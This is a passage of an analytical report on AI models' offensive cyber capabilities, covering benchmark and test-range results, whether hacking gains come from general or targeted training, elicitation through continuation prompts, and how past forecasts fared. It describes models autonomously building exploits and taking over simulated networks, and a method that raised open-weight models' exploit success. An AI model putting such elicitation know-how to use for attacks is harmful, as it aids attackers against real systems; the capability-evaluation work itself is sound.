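AISI was also struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. This may not be a new ability, because AISI's earlier ranges had planted routes, so models had less need to do original research. Sol had already done something similar on single targets. Irregular describes how Sol noticed a bug fix that developers had added to a program's public code 55 minutes before the test began, worked out that the installed version was still vulnerable, and built a working exploit within hours. Sol also found a zero-day in a popular database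 system that would typically take an experienced person several days to find and exploit. GPT-5.5 had also found the most serious of these flaws.

Sol's main weakness was combining such skills. Irregular found that it solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 28 percent of attempts. Irregular also found that it performed worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period. A moderate gain in reliability could quickly raise the completion rate of a model like this.

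A rough calculation suggests that reliability alone can't explain the Zero Energy results, though. If CyScenarioBench behaved like a chain of equally hard steps, the rise from 27 to 59 percent would mean that Sol failed about 2.5 times as often per step as GPT-6 Astra, since ln 0.27 / ln 0.59 ≈ 2.5. If GPT-6 Astra's true completion rate on Zero Energy was only 76 percent, the lowest that comfortably fits its 11 successes, Sol should have finished about half its runs (0.76^2.5 ≈ 0.5), but it finished none. The calculation is crude, because CyScenarioBench averages over easy and hard scenarios, but the gap is too wide for rounding to explain.

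Zero Energy may contain at least one obstacle that GPT-6 Astra could overcome and Sol could not, which would be a real jump in a particular skill. Alternatively, Sol may have run out of time or tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and if Sol were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, it would have needed about 118 hours, or nearly five days, for a typical run. With a limit well below that, a model could have failed every time despite making steady progress. Irregular found that successful runs cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol at the same price per token, which gives this second explanation some support. AISI could distinguish between the two explanations by giving Sol a much larger budget.

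### Which jumps survive a finer measure

CyScenarioBench covers models from both cases, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6 percent of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2 percent and its successor, Mythos 5, 36.7 percent. Sol scored about the same as Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59 percent. The test gives no credit for unfinished attacks, which should make it prone to artificial jumps. Yet the results, from about ten scenarios and seven models, include several scores between zero and the highest. The ability to carry out long attacks has grown very fast, but the evidence doesn't show it appearing all at once.

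The jump on The Last Ones is mostly steep but continuous progress when we count the steps completed. The jump in exploit-building looks more sudden. On ExploitBench, every other model tested under the same conditions had a success rate near zero at the final stage, and the stage-by-stage scores gave no indication that Mythos Preview would take full control in half the cases. Even this doesn't quite meet the strict definition of a sudden gain, which requires the rise to come from a small improvement in general ability. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, but we can't tell from that how much better it was in general. Epoch AI found an early version of Mythos Preview to be about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which suggests that there were intermediate levels of ability between Opus 4.6 and the released Mythos Preview.

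It is unclear whether there was a jump in models' ability to find vulnerabilities, because nobody has separated the effect of the model's skill from that of the money spent on searching. The Cooling Tower and Zero Energy results can't show whether there was a jump either, until testers publish how far the failing models got. For Zero Energy, tests of more models could also help. AISI plans to test other developers' models on the range, and Mythos 5 would be especially informative because its CyScenarioBench score lies between those of Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If it solved Zero Energy in some runs and failed in others, the ability probably came gradually. If it failed every time even with a very large budget, a single missing skill would become the more likely explanation.

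## Whether the gains come from general skill or targeted training

A model can get better at hacking because it has become a better programmer and reasoner, because it practised on security tasks during training, or because testers have learned to get more out of it. Anthropic gave the first explanation when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7th, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. It describes the model's skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and adds that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This is plausible, because repairing a flaw requires understanding how the program goes wrong, which is also much of the work of exploiting it.

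The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training that happened to build hacking skill. A model could spend much of its training finding memory errors in large programs without anyone at the company thinking of this as hacking practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing and safety, doesn't settle the question. It describes training on public, private and model-generated data, followed by "substantial" further training to make the model a good assistant, but it doesn't list the subjects of the training tasks.

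### The case for targeted training

Soon after the announcement, an outside researcher suggested that Mythos Preview was probably the first model Anthropic had seriously trained with reinforcement learning to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The researcher had no inside information and called the idea highly speculative, but gave several reasons.

Hacking suits this kind of training well because success is easy to check and there is a huge amount of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic also had most of what it needed. It had built simulated environments for teaching its models to program, and it could have turned its regular safety tests of their hacking ability into training tasks. Mythos Preview's gains were also uneven: very large in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other subjects. A bigger model usually brings modest gains in all subjects,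 whereas sharp rises in one skill, such as competition mathematics in 2025, tend to come from training on that skill.

Hacking is well suited to targeted training and the equipment was available, so Anthropic could have trained its models this way, but that doesn't show that it did. The uneven gains are better evidence, but an all-or-nothing score can also rise sharply when the skills behind it improve moderately. In a test on old flaws in the Firefox browser, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 70.8 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent, though Opus 4.8 often got partway. On CyberGym, where a model only has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent. This pattern could come from a general improvement, if the last stage of an exploit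 is the hardest, or from targeted practice on that stage.

Anthropic's models began improving faster at exploiting smart contracts before Mythos Preview, which is weak evidence against the idea that a new training method introduced with that model caused the speed-up. Cheng and colleagues found that the simulated money the models could steal doubled about every 1.1 months before Claude Opus 4.5, and about every 0.7 months from that model onwards. The evidence is weak because these totals depend heavily on a few valuable contracts.

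Gains between versions of one model, such as the one AISI found between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, don't show whether general skill or targeted training is responsible either. The two checkpoints probably share most or all of their pre-training, so if the gain was real, it most likely came from later training. That fits the view that reinforcement learning matters a lot for hacking, but the later training could have consisted of ordinary programming tasks.

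### Models that Anthropic kept away from security tasks

Much better evidence came on July 24th, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided" such training for both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Any improvement in hacking ability between the two models should therefore come from general skill.

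Anthropic also combines the results of many tests into a single index of general ability. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which allows a comparison of two models with about the same general ability, one of which Anthropic says it kept away from security tasks. The table compares both models with Opus 4.8 at building exploits and carrying out long attacks. The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

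| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full control in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, nine long scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control of about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

OSS-Fuzz here means Anthropic's own test on open-source programs, in which the model has to find a flaw by itself and then exploit it.

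The rise from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench is the strongest evidence for untargeted gains. Anthropic kept both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 away from security tasks, but Opus 4.8 almost never took full control, while Opus 5 did so in about a quarter of its runs. Opus 5 also reached slightly more of ExploitBench's 16 stages on average than Mythos Preview (10.1 compared with 9.9). So even if targeted training produced the jump in April, general improvement brought another model to a similar level on this test less than four months later.

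General ability isn't the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 remained well ahead of Opus 5 in every row. The difference was almost entirely in exploiting flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 caused at least a crash in 79.4 percent of targets and Mythos 5 in 80 percent. It is harder to tell how much Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 at causing crashes, because the July card gives the older model 38.5 percent and the June card gives it 61.5. These add up to exactly 100, so one of them may be the share of targets where the model failed.

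The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness at combining exploits partly to Anthropic avoiding security tasks in its training. That is a natural reading, but it assumes that the Mythos models were trained on such tasks, and the sections on training and hacking ability in the Mythos 5 card don't say whether they were. It seems odd for Anthropic to stress that it avoided security tasks for some models if it never used them for any. Perhaps it trained Mythos 5 on them but not Mythos Preview, which would be consistent with everything it has published.

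Model size could also explain the gap. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, so it may well be a smaller model. A larger model might know more of the obscure details that exploits depend on without scoring higher on an index based mostly on other subjects. The index is also imprecise. Its 95 percent intervals run from 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and from 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5, so the models' true scores could differ by several points in either direction.

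Opus 5's gains could also have been more targeted than they appear, because Anthropic trains its models partly on text generated by other models. If some of that text came from a Mythos model working on difficult code, Opus 5 could have learned indirectly from that model, even though nobody gave Opus 5 a security task.

AISI's tests of Opus 5 suggest that general skill is enough for some kinds of attack. An early checkpoint finished one test range, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. On Doing Life, a newer range with basic defences such as antivirus software, it got as far as step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. These ranges contain weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model can get through by exploring patiently and keeping track of what it has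 found, which are skills any good agent needs. Opus 5 fell behind at building new exploits for a modern browser, which takes more specialised knowledge.

Anthropic also says that it didn't optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for hacking and that the model's skill probably comes from its general abilities. Sonnet 5 took full control in none of its ExploitBench runs and completed only 3.3 percent of the CyScenarioBench attempts. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 show that a capable general model can still be poor at building exploits. But if targeted training were essential, we would expect to see a model that matched the general ability of Mythos 5 and remained near zero at hacking, and no model in these comparisons did.

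Similar growth rates in hacking and programming are much weaker evidence than these comparisons. The rates could be similar because the two skills have a common source, or because developers were training on more of both kinds of task at the same time.

ITPro reports that Anthropic also experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. The model still solved almost half of AISI's expert-level puzzles. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it would have scored without the experiment, so the experiment may have had some effect, but it didn't produce a model that could program well but not hack.

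### Getting more out of the same model

Scores can also rise through better elicitation, even when a developer doesn't change the model. Snell and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out more ability too.

AISI now allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges, 40 times the limit it uses for its time horizons. When a new test allows many more tokens than an old one, part of the apparent growth in ability therefore comes from the higher limit.

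But a larger budget doesn't help if the model stops before using it. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench with a limit of 2,000 model responses per run. When a run ended as soon as the model reported being finished or stuck, more than 90% of runs ended before the limit. When the researchers told the models to keep going and let them continue from summaries of their earlier work, MiMo's average rose from 3.0 to 5.4 of the 16 stages, and DeepSeek's from 3.1 to 4.9.

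The gains soon got smaller. DeepSeek gained about 1.6 stages between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, by which time it was trying to stop in about 42 percent of its turns. It also often wrote in its summaries that a stage was impossible, but in the cases the researchers compared, it later reached about a tenth of those stages.

Kang and colleagues therefore restarted the model from a summary whenever it kept giving up, and had it record such judgements as unproven. They measured the share of stages MiMo reached at least once in three runs, on the 21 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. That share was 32.4 percent with the original stopping rule, 53.3 percent with ordinary summaries and 67.0 percent with the new method. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6 percent on the same vulnerabilities, but it had only 300 turns and MiMo had up to 2,000, so this doesn't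 show that MiMo is the better model. The differences between MiMo's own scores show that a tester could have greatly underestimated a model that anyone can download.

Prompts to continue made much less difference to Anthropic's strongest models. Within 300 turns, they raised Opus 5's average on ExploitBench from 9.6 to 10.1 stages, and Mythos 5's from 10.4 to about 10.8. The two experiments used different turn limits, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the gap between frontier and open-weight models comes from persistence. Developers may have trained the strongest models to persist. If so, users of weaker models can make up for the lack of that training with prompts to continue.

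Elicitation probably explains little of the jump to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, every model had the same tools and 300-turn limit, and Mythos Preview did far better than the rest. Elicitation matters more when comparing tests from different dates and when estimating what a patient user could get an existing model to do.

### When AI speeds up the research

General ability can improve faster if AI systems help develop their successors. In April, the Mythos Preview system card acknowledged that the model's gains were above the earlier trend, but attributed them to factors other than AI speeding up research. Anthropic was less confident in its overall conclusion about this risk than for any earlier model. By July, the Opus 5 card described a meaningful acceleration from AI, mostly in carrying out engineering work, but less than a sustained doubling of the overall pace.

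Independent reviewers were more worried. In May, METR (2026) criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. METR also thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

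Anthropic publishes only part of its internal measures of this acceleration, for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't easily check its conclusions. In October 2026, METR published an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic.

Faster research would probably speed up gains in hacking too, because they come partly from general skill. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task a model can complete grows about 6-fold in a year. If the pace of progress doubled, the doubling time would fall to 2.35 months and the length would grow about 34-fold in a year.

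Forecasting from a trend line means assuming that whatever drove past progress will keep growing as it did before. That assumption fails if better models speed up the research that produces still better models. The change can be hard to see at first. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first two doublings would take 8.9 months instead of 9.4, a difference too small to detect with AISI's data. The first ten would take about 31 months instead of 47.

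AI could also speed up targeted training. Building the practice environments and automatic checks is the kind of engineering work that Anthropic says AI already accelerates. A developer that decides to train on security tasks might therefore need less time to prepare than it would have a year earlier.

### What each explanation implies for forecasts

If hacking ability comes mainly from general skill, outsiders can forecast it from scores on ordinary tests, much as Ruan and colleagues predicted agents' results from standard tests. Such forecasts would have a wide margin of error. A forecaster who knew only that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had nearly the same general ability might have expected Opus 5 to match Mythos 5's 88 percent on the Firefox test, but it scored 52 percent. That forecast would have been off by 36 points. A forecaster who assumed Opus 5 would stay near Opus 4.8's 9 percent, because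 Anthropic hadn't trained it to hack, would have been off by about 43.

The developer has a further advantage because it sees signs of general ability early. Anthropic says that signs during training suggested Mythos Preview had very strong general capabilities. This led it to hold a 24-hour internal safety review before letting staff use the model widely on February 24th, six weeks before the public announcement.

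Gains from targeted training depend on a developer's private decision, so outsiders can't predict them from past trends. A model's hacking score could rise sharply while its general scores hardly moved, just because the developer had added a large set of security tasks. The developer would know this in advance and could use the early part of the training run to estimate the final scores, while governments and defenders might be taken completely by surprise. Developers could easily reduce this difference in knowledge by stating in every system card whether the training included security tasks and roughly how much. Anthropic did this for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but the training section of its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, its strongest model at the time, again describes the data only in general terms. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests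 in the card.

Gains from elicitation can arrive months after a model's release and without any action by its developer, so they follow neither pattern. MiMo's score doubled because three researchers changed how they managed its notes. Forecasters therefore need to state the budget and tools they assume when predicting a model's abilities, and testers who want to know what attackers could do with a model next year need to give it more time and help than attackers use today.

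## How past forecasts of AI cyber ability turned out

Forecasters have published predictions about AI hacking with specific dates since at least January 2024, and enough of those dates have passed to compare some predictions with what happened. Most of the numerical predictions concern Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional competitions. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours per task. The best AI score was 35 percent when the first of these forecasts began in late 2024, and 82 percent at the end of 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 100 percent, though the company ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its testing equipment.

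### Forecasts from trend lines

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made their forecast that February in two steps. They first fitted a straight line between models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve between the ratings and the test scores:

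rating = *a* × date + *b*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*c* × rating + *d*)))

The method works only if hacking improves along with general ability, because the ratings don't measure hacking. Pimpale and colleagues chose it after backtesting six methods on 38 models and six general tests. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 points, while predicting the ratings first, then the scores, reduced it to 9.5. Using a combined test score instead of the ratings did slightly better, at 8.2, but many of the newest models lacked the necessary scores.

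The forecasts for January 2026 were a Cybench score of 55 percent with a simple set of tools and 66 percent with the best published set-ups. The actual score was 82 percent, so the forecasts were 27 and 16 points too low. The 16-point error is not much larger than the backtests would suggest, especially since some of them looked only two months ahead and this forecast looked almost a year ahead. The curve implied by the higher forecast reaches 82 percent in about July 2026, so that forecast was about six months too slow.

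Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. They fitted their curves mostly to models that were not trained to reason at length, and did not allow for the larger token budgets that reasoning models can use. They also noticed that few people had yet tried hard to get good results on Cybench. The best published set-ups raised the forecast by only 11 points on Cybench, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The "high-elicitation" forecast for hacking therefore assumed much less elicitation than the one for programming.

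They also predicted when the best score would reach 90 percent, with a central estimate of December 2026 and a 95 percent range from April 2026 to April 2029. Mythos Preview's perfect score came right at the start of that range. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed 90 percent already in February, ten months before the central estimate and two months before the start of the range. AI World reports that it solved nearly every task when it had 30 tries at each, and it also scored 100 percent on single attempts in Anthropic's corrected figures. Some doubt remains because a model that solved the other 35 tasks but failed all five missing ones would score 87.5 percent on the full test.

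The scores used to judge these forecasts have errors too. Anthropic found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong in earlier tests. Its corrected score for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, is 89 percent. If the right figure for the end of 2025 is 89 percent rather than 82, the forecast of 66 was 23 points too low.

### Forecasts by people

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that collected predictions from 421 people between November 30th, 2024 and January 20th, 2025. The median prediction for the best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 62 percent. This was 20 points too low, even though half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

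The error looks larger in terms of odds. The respondents expected the odds to triple, from 0.54 to 1.6, but the odds rose more than eightfold, to 4.6. If the odds grew at a steady percentage rate, the progress respondents expected in a year took about six months.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some hadn't extended the existing trend and said only that the test looked hard. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of strong hacking ability would bring unwelcome attention. This second group was predicting what developers would report as well as what AI could do, and was wrong about the reporting.

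The current scores listed in the survey may also have affected the predictions. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, and the organisers updated the listed scores for three of the five tests. They listed no new score for Cybench or for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, and predictions fell furthest below the actual results on those two tests. On FrontierMath, where the listed score rose from 2 to 24 percent, the median prediction was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent.

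A smaller group of eight people on the forecasting website Metaculus did better, with a combined prediction of 70.3 percent for the same Cybench question, according to Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. They also gave an 85 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk to "medium" or higher in 2025, compared with the survey's median of 60 percent. OpenAI did raise it. Eight people are too few to show that Metaculus forecasters are better in general, and they may have answered later, with more information.

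The most accurate forecast of the 2025 score came from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. *Security Forecast* predicted that the best model would score 80 percent on Cybench in December 2025 and 100 percent in December 2026. The actual 2025 score was 82 percent, but the forecast allowed ten attempts per task, with feedback on whether each was correct, and included unreleased models. Under those conditions, the score would probably have been higher. The forecast also required the model to cost no more than a human doing the same work, so an exact comparison is impossible. A model reached 100 percent at least eight months before the predicted date.

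| Forecast | Made | Cybench score predicted for about the end of 2025 | Error against 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple tools | February 2025 | 55% | 27 points too low |
| Binksmith and colleagues' survey, median | November 2024 to January 2025 | 62% | 20 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best set-ups | February 2025 | 66% | 16 points too low |
| Metaculus | By February 2025 | 70% | 12 points too low |
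| Dean, ten attempts | April 2025 | 80% | 2 points too low, probably more on equal terms |

Dean also predicted how the "hacking horizon" would grow. This is the length of hacking task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need. Dean expected it to rise from 10 minutes in December 2024 to 50 minutes a year later and five hours by December 2026, which implies a doubling time of 5.2 months in the first year and 4.6 in the second. That pace was about right, judging by the estimate of 4.7 months that AISI published in February 2026, ten months after Dean's forecast. The lengths themselves are hard to check because nobody has measured the horizon for teams of five.

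The scenario's more dramatic predictions are for 2027, when the horizon grows to 24 hours by April, 400 hours by August and 200,000 hours by December, by then doubling about every two weeks. Dean assumed that AI would by that point speed up AI research a thousandfold, and that hacking would improve with it. The accuracy of the 2025 forecast is only weak evidence for these predictions, because that forecast came from fitting a curve to past scores, while the 2027 figures come from the assumption about research.

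Surveys of experts have asked more about harm than about test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the panel's forecasts mostly fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a single median doesn't show how widely their views ranged.

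In May and June 2026 the panel predicted the cybercrime losses that victims would report to the FBI. Reported losses had doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's predictions under slow and rapid AI progress. The last column shows losses if they kept growing by about 27 percent a year, as they did between 2022 and 2025.

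| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Past growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even the prediction for rapid progress falls below the simple trend by 2031. The experts may be right, since few things grow by 27 percent a year for long. But some respondents who underestimated Cybench scores had also failed to extend the trend. The total for 2026 will be the first real check, though an imperfect one, because reported losses include much ordinary fraud and depend on how many victims come forward.

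The same survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that US, UK or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On June 12th, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because the question covered only first releases, and Anthropic had already released both models. The forecast is still open, even though a government intervened much sooner than most of the experts would probably have guessed.

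### The British government's forecasts

The NCSC has published three forward-looking assessments of AI and hacking. It words its judgements using a fixed government scale, on which "unlikely" means a chance of about 25 to 35 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" at least 95 percent. This makes them easier to score than forecasts written in ordinary prose.

The first forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024), covered the period to 2025. NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. Both judgements seem to have held. In its *Annual Review 2024* (2024), NCSC said criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, though it was assessing its own forecast. Test results fit the second judgement, since no model could solve any of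 AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) has a more mixed record. The agency expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps find vulnerabilities and build exploits. This was a good forecast, since the largest jump in test results in 2026 was in exploit-building. The agency also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which was correct but gave defenders no indication of what to expect.

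The NCSC judgement that looks worst is that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network without human help. This doesn't prove the judgement wrong, because the NCSC was writing about real attackers and the simulated network had no active defenders. But it does show that the models' lack of skill, one of the main obstacles the agency was counting on, was disappearing well before 2027.

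One such attack before the end of 2027 would not show that the NCSC judged badly, since events with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten. To find out whether the agency's "unlikely" is too low, someone would have to count how often the events it described that way occurred, across many judgements.

The NCSC also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states with enough money, data and expertise would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations. But commercial developers produced the strongest hacking models of 2026, so whether other attackers can use them now depends largely on those companies' safeguards and access rules rather than on the attackers' own resources.

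The third assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), came out in November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the agency that month judged it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations. These uses of AI were not yet normal, and most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception.

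Nobody can score these judgements yet, and doing so may be difficult even in 2028, because investigators may not be able to tell whether AI wrote a piece of malware and "routinely" has no agreed threshold. The evidence also changed within weeks of the NCSC publishing its annual review on November 3rd. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10th to 13th, and at the start of December the NCSC was writing of a "major step change". The second and third assessments were 18 months apart. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task a model can complete grows about 14-fold in that time.

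Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". This is the hardest official forecast to score because de Zoete gave no date or probability. We know he overestimated how long it would hold, but not by how much.

The expectation was optimistic by AISI's own figures. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it would have roughly doubled over the five months of work on the range. To last another year after that, the range would have to take an expert about 12 times as long as the longest task models could reliably do when the design began. It would have to take about 58 times as long if the doubling time were 2.9 months, which AISI's trend implies at larger token budgets. This calculation assumes difficulty depends only on length, but it shows how quickly a test can become outdated while people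 are still building it.

### Turning expert judgement into estimates of damage

Forecasts of test scores don't say how much harm will follow. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to fill this gap with models like those that engineers use for nuclear power plants. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. Researchers first choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack, and then calculate

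yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Suppose 200 groups each make ten attempts a year, 3 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly damage is then $60 million. The researchers estimate each quantity first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers with a model that has a particular score on a test such as Cybench. The difference between the two damage totals is the estimated damage due to AI.

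There are few records of damage attributable to AI, so most of these numbers come from experts. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, experts give a best guess and a range for each number separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. A computer then draws random values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks.

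People can check a model's numerical predictions later. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses hardly change, its makers know that something is wrong, whereas almost any outcome could fit a prediction of "significantly" more damage. Splitting an attack into stages also shows which stage contributes most to the uncertainty, and so where better tests would help most.

But multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack makes disagreements between experts much larger. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports one case in which two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. If one panel put the chance of success at 50 percent for each of five stages and the other put it at 66.6 percent, the first would imply that 3 percent of attacks succeed and the second 13 percent, so their damage estimates would differ by a factor of about four. The gap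 would be smaller if each panel were higher on some stages and lower on others, but experts who all underestimate AI would probably do so at every stage.

Experts who know both AI and cybercrime are also scarce, so researchers have tried using language models in their place. In *Scalable Delphi*, a panel of language models came within 5.0 points of one of the human panels. The models' estimates also had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with real results on three cyber tests, where 1 is perfect. Neither result rules out a consistent bias, because the human panel could itself be wrong, and estimates that are all 20 points too low can still have a correlation of 1 with the truth.

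Another problem with linking damage to a test score is that models can saturate the test. Murray and colleagues cite earlier work that linked damage to Cybench scores, and the best models saturated Cybench within months. Any better model would now get the same damage estimate, so researchers would have to ask the experts again using a harder test.

### Whether the errors are mostly in one direction

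All five forecasts of the 2025 Cybench score were too low. The forecasts are not independent, because they concern the same test in the same year, two come from the same study, and Dean helped run the survey. Their misses are therefore closer to one shared surprise than to five separate errors. Five independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too high or too low, would all miss in the same direction only one time in 16, but that calculation does not apply here.

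The survey's other questions are a better test, because the organisers chose them before anyone knew the answers. The median forecast was 13 points too low on OSWorld, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Respondents also predicted about half the actual revenue of three leading AI companies and about three times the actual level of public concern about technology. These errors don't look like a general tendency to expect slow progress. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were also mixed. For models using the best set-ups, they were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified but too low on RE-Bench, where they predicted 0.73 and the result was 1.13.

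The evidence of bias is stronger for hacking because it doesn't all come from Cybench. Newer models beat both of AISI's trend lines and both of Lyptus Research's, and the NCSC expected people to stay involved in attacks that models can now carry out alone in simulations. The errors were also fairly consistent in size. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90 percent on Cybench to take 22 months, and it probably took about 12. Dean expected a perfect score after 20 months, and it came after 10 to 12. The survey's respondents expected a year's progress to take twice as long as it did. As a rough correction, a forecaster could therefore halve the predicted waiting time for a hacking milestone.

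That correction could easily make forecasts worse. It would have done so for the programming forecasts, which were already too high, and for Dean's doubling times, which were about right. If forecasters now fit their trends only to recent models and allow for large token budgets, they have already corrected much of the bias, and halving their estimates would correct it twice.

Checking forecasts before their deadlines also makes them look slower than they were. If a milestone forecast for 2028 arrives early, we know right away that the forecast was too slow, but if it is going to arrive late, we won't know until 2028 has ended. The record as of December 2026 therefore leaves out many of the forecasts that will prove too fast. If *AI 2027* is far too fast about hacking, we will only find out during 2027.

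People also remember surprises better than successful predictions. De Zoete's remark made the news because the range was solved at once, and a post saying that a range had lasted as long as expected would have attracted little attention. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, later published an essay called "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)". Her essay is evidence that even very good forecasters have underestimated progress, but people who overestimated it may be less likely to write about their mistakes.

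News reports can misrepresent a measurement as a failed forecast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) says new models surpassed AISI's earlier projections, but AISI had not meant its trend line as a prediction.

Forecasters can correct for some of this by extending their ranges further on the early side, as well as by moving the central date. Pimpale and colleagues' range for when AI would score 90 percent on Cybench extended 28 months after the central estimate but only eight months before it. AI reached that score earlier than the central estimate.

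## How quickly test abilities turn into real attacks

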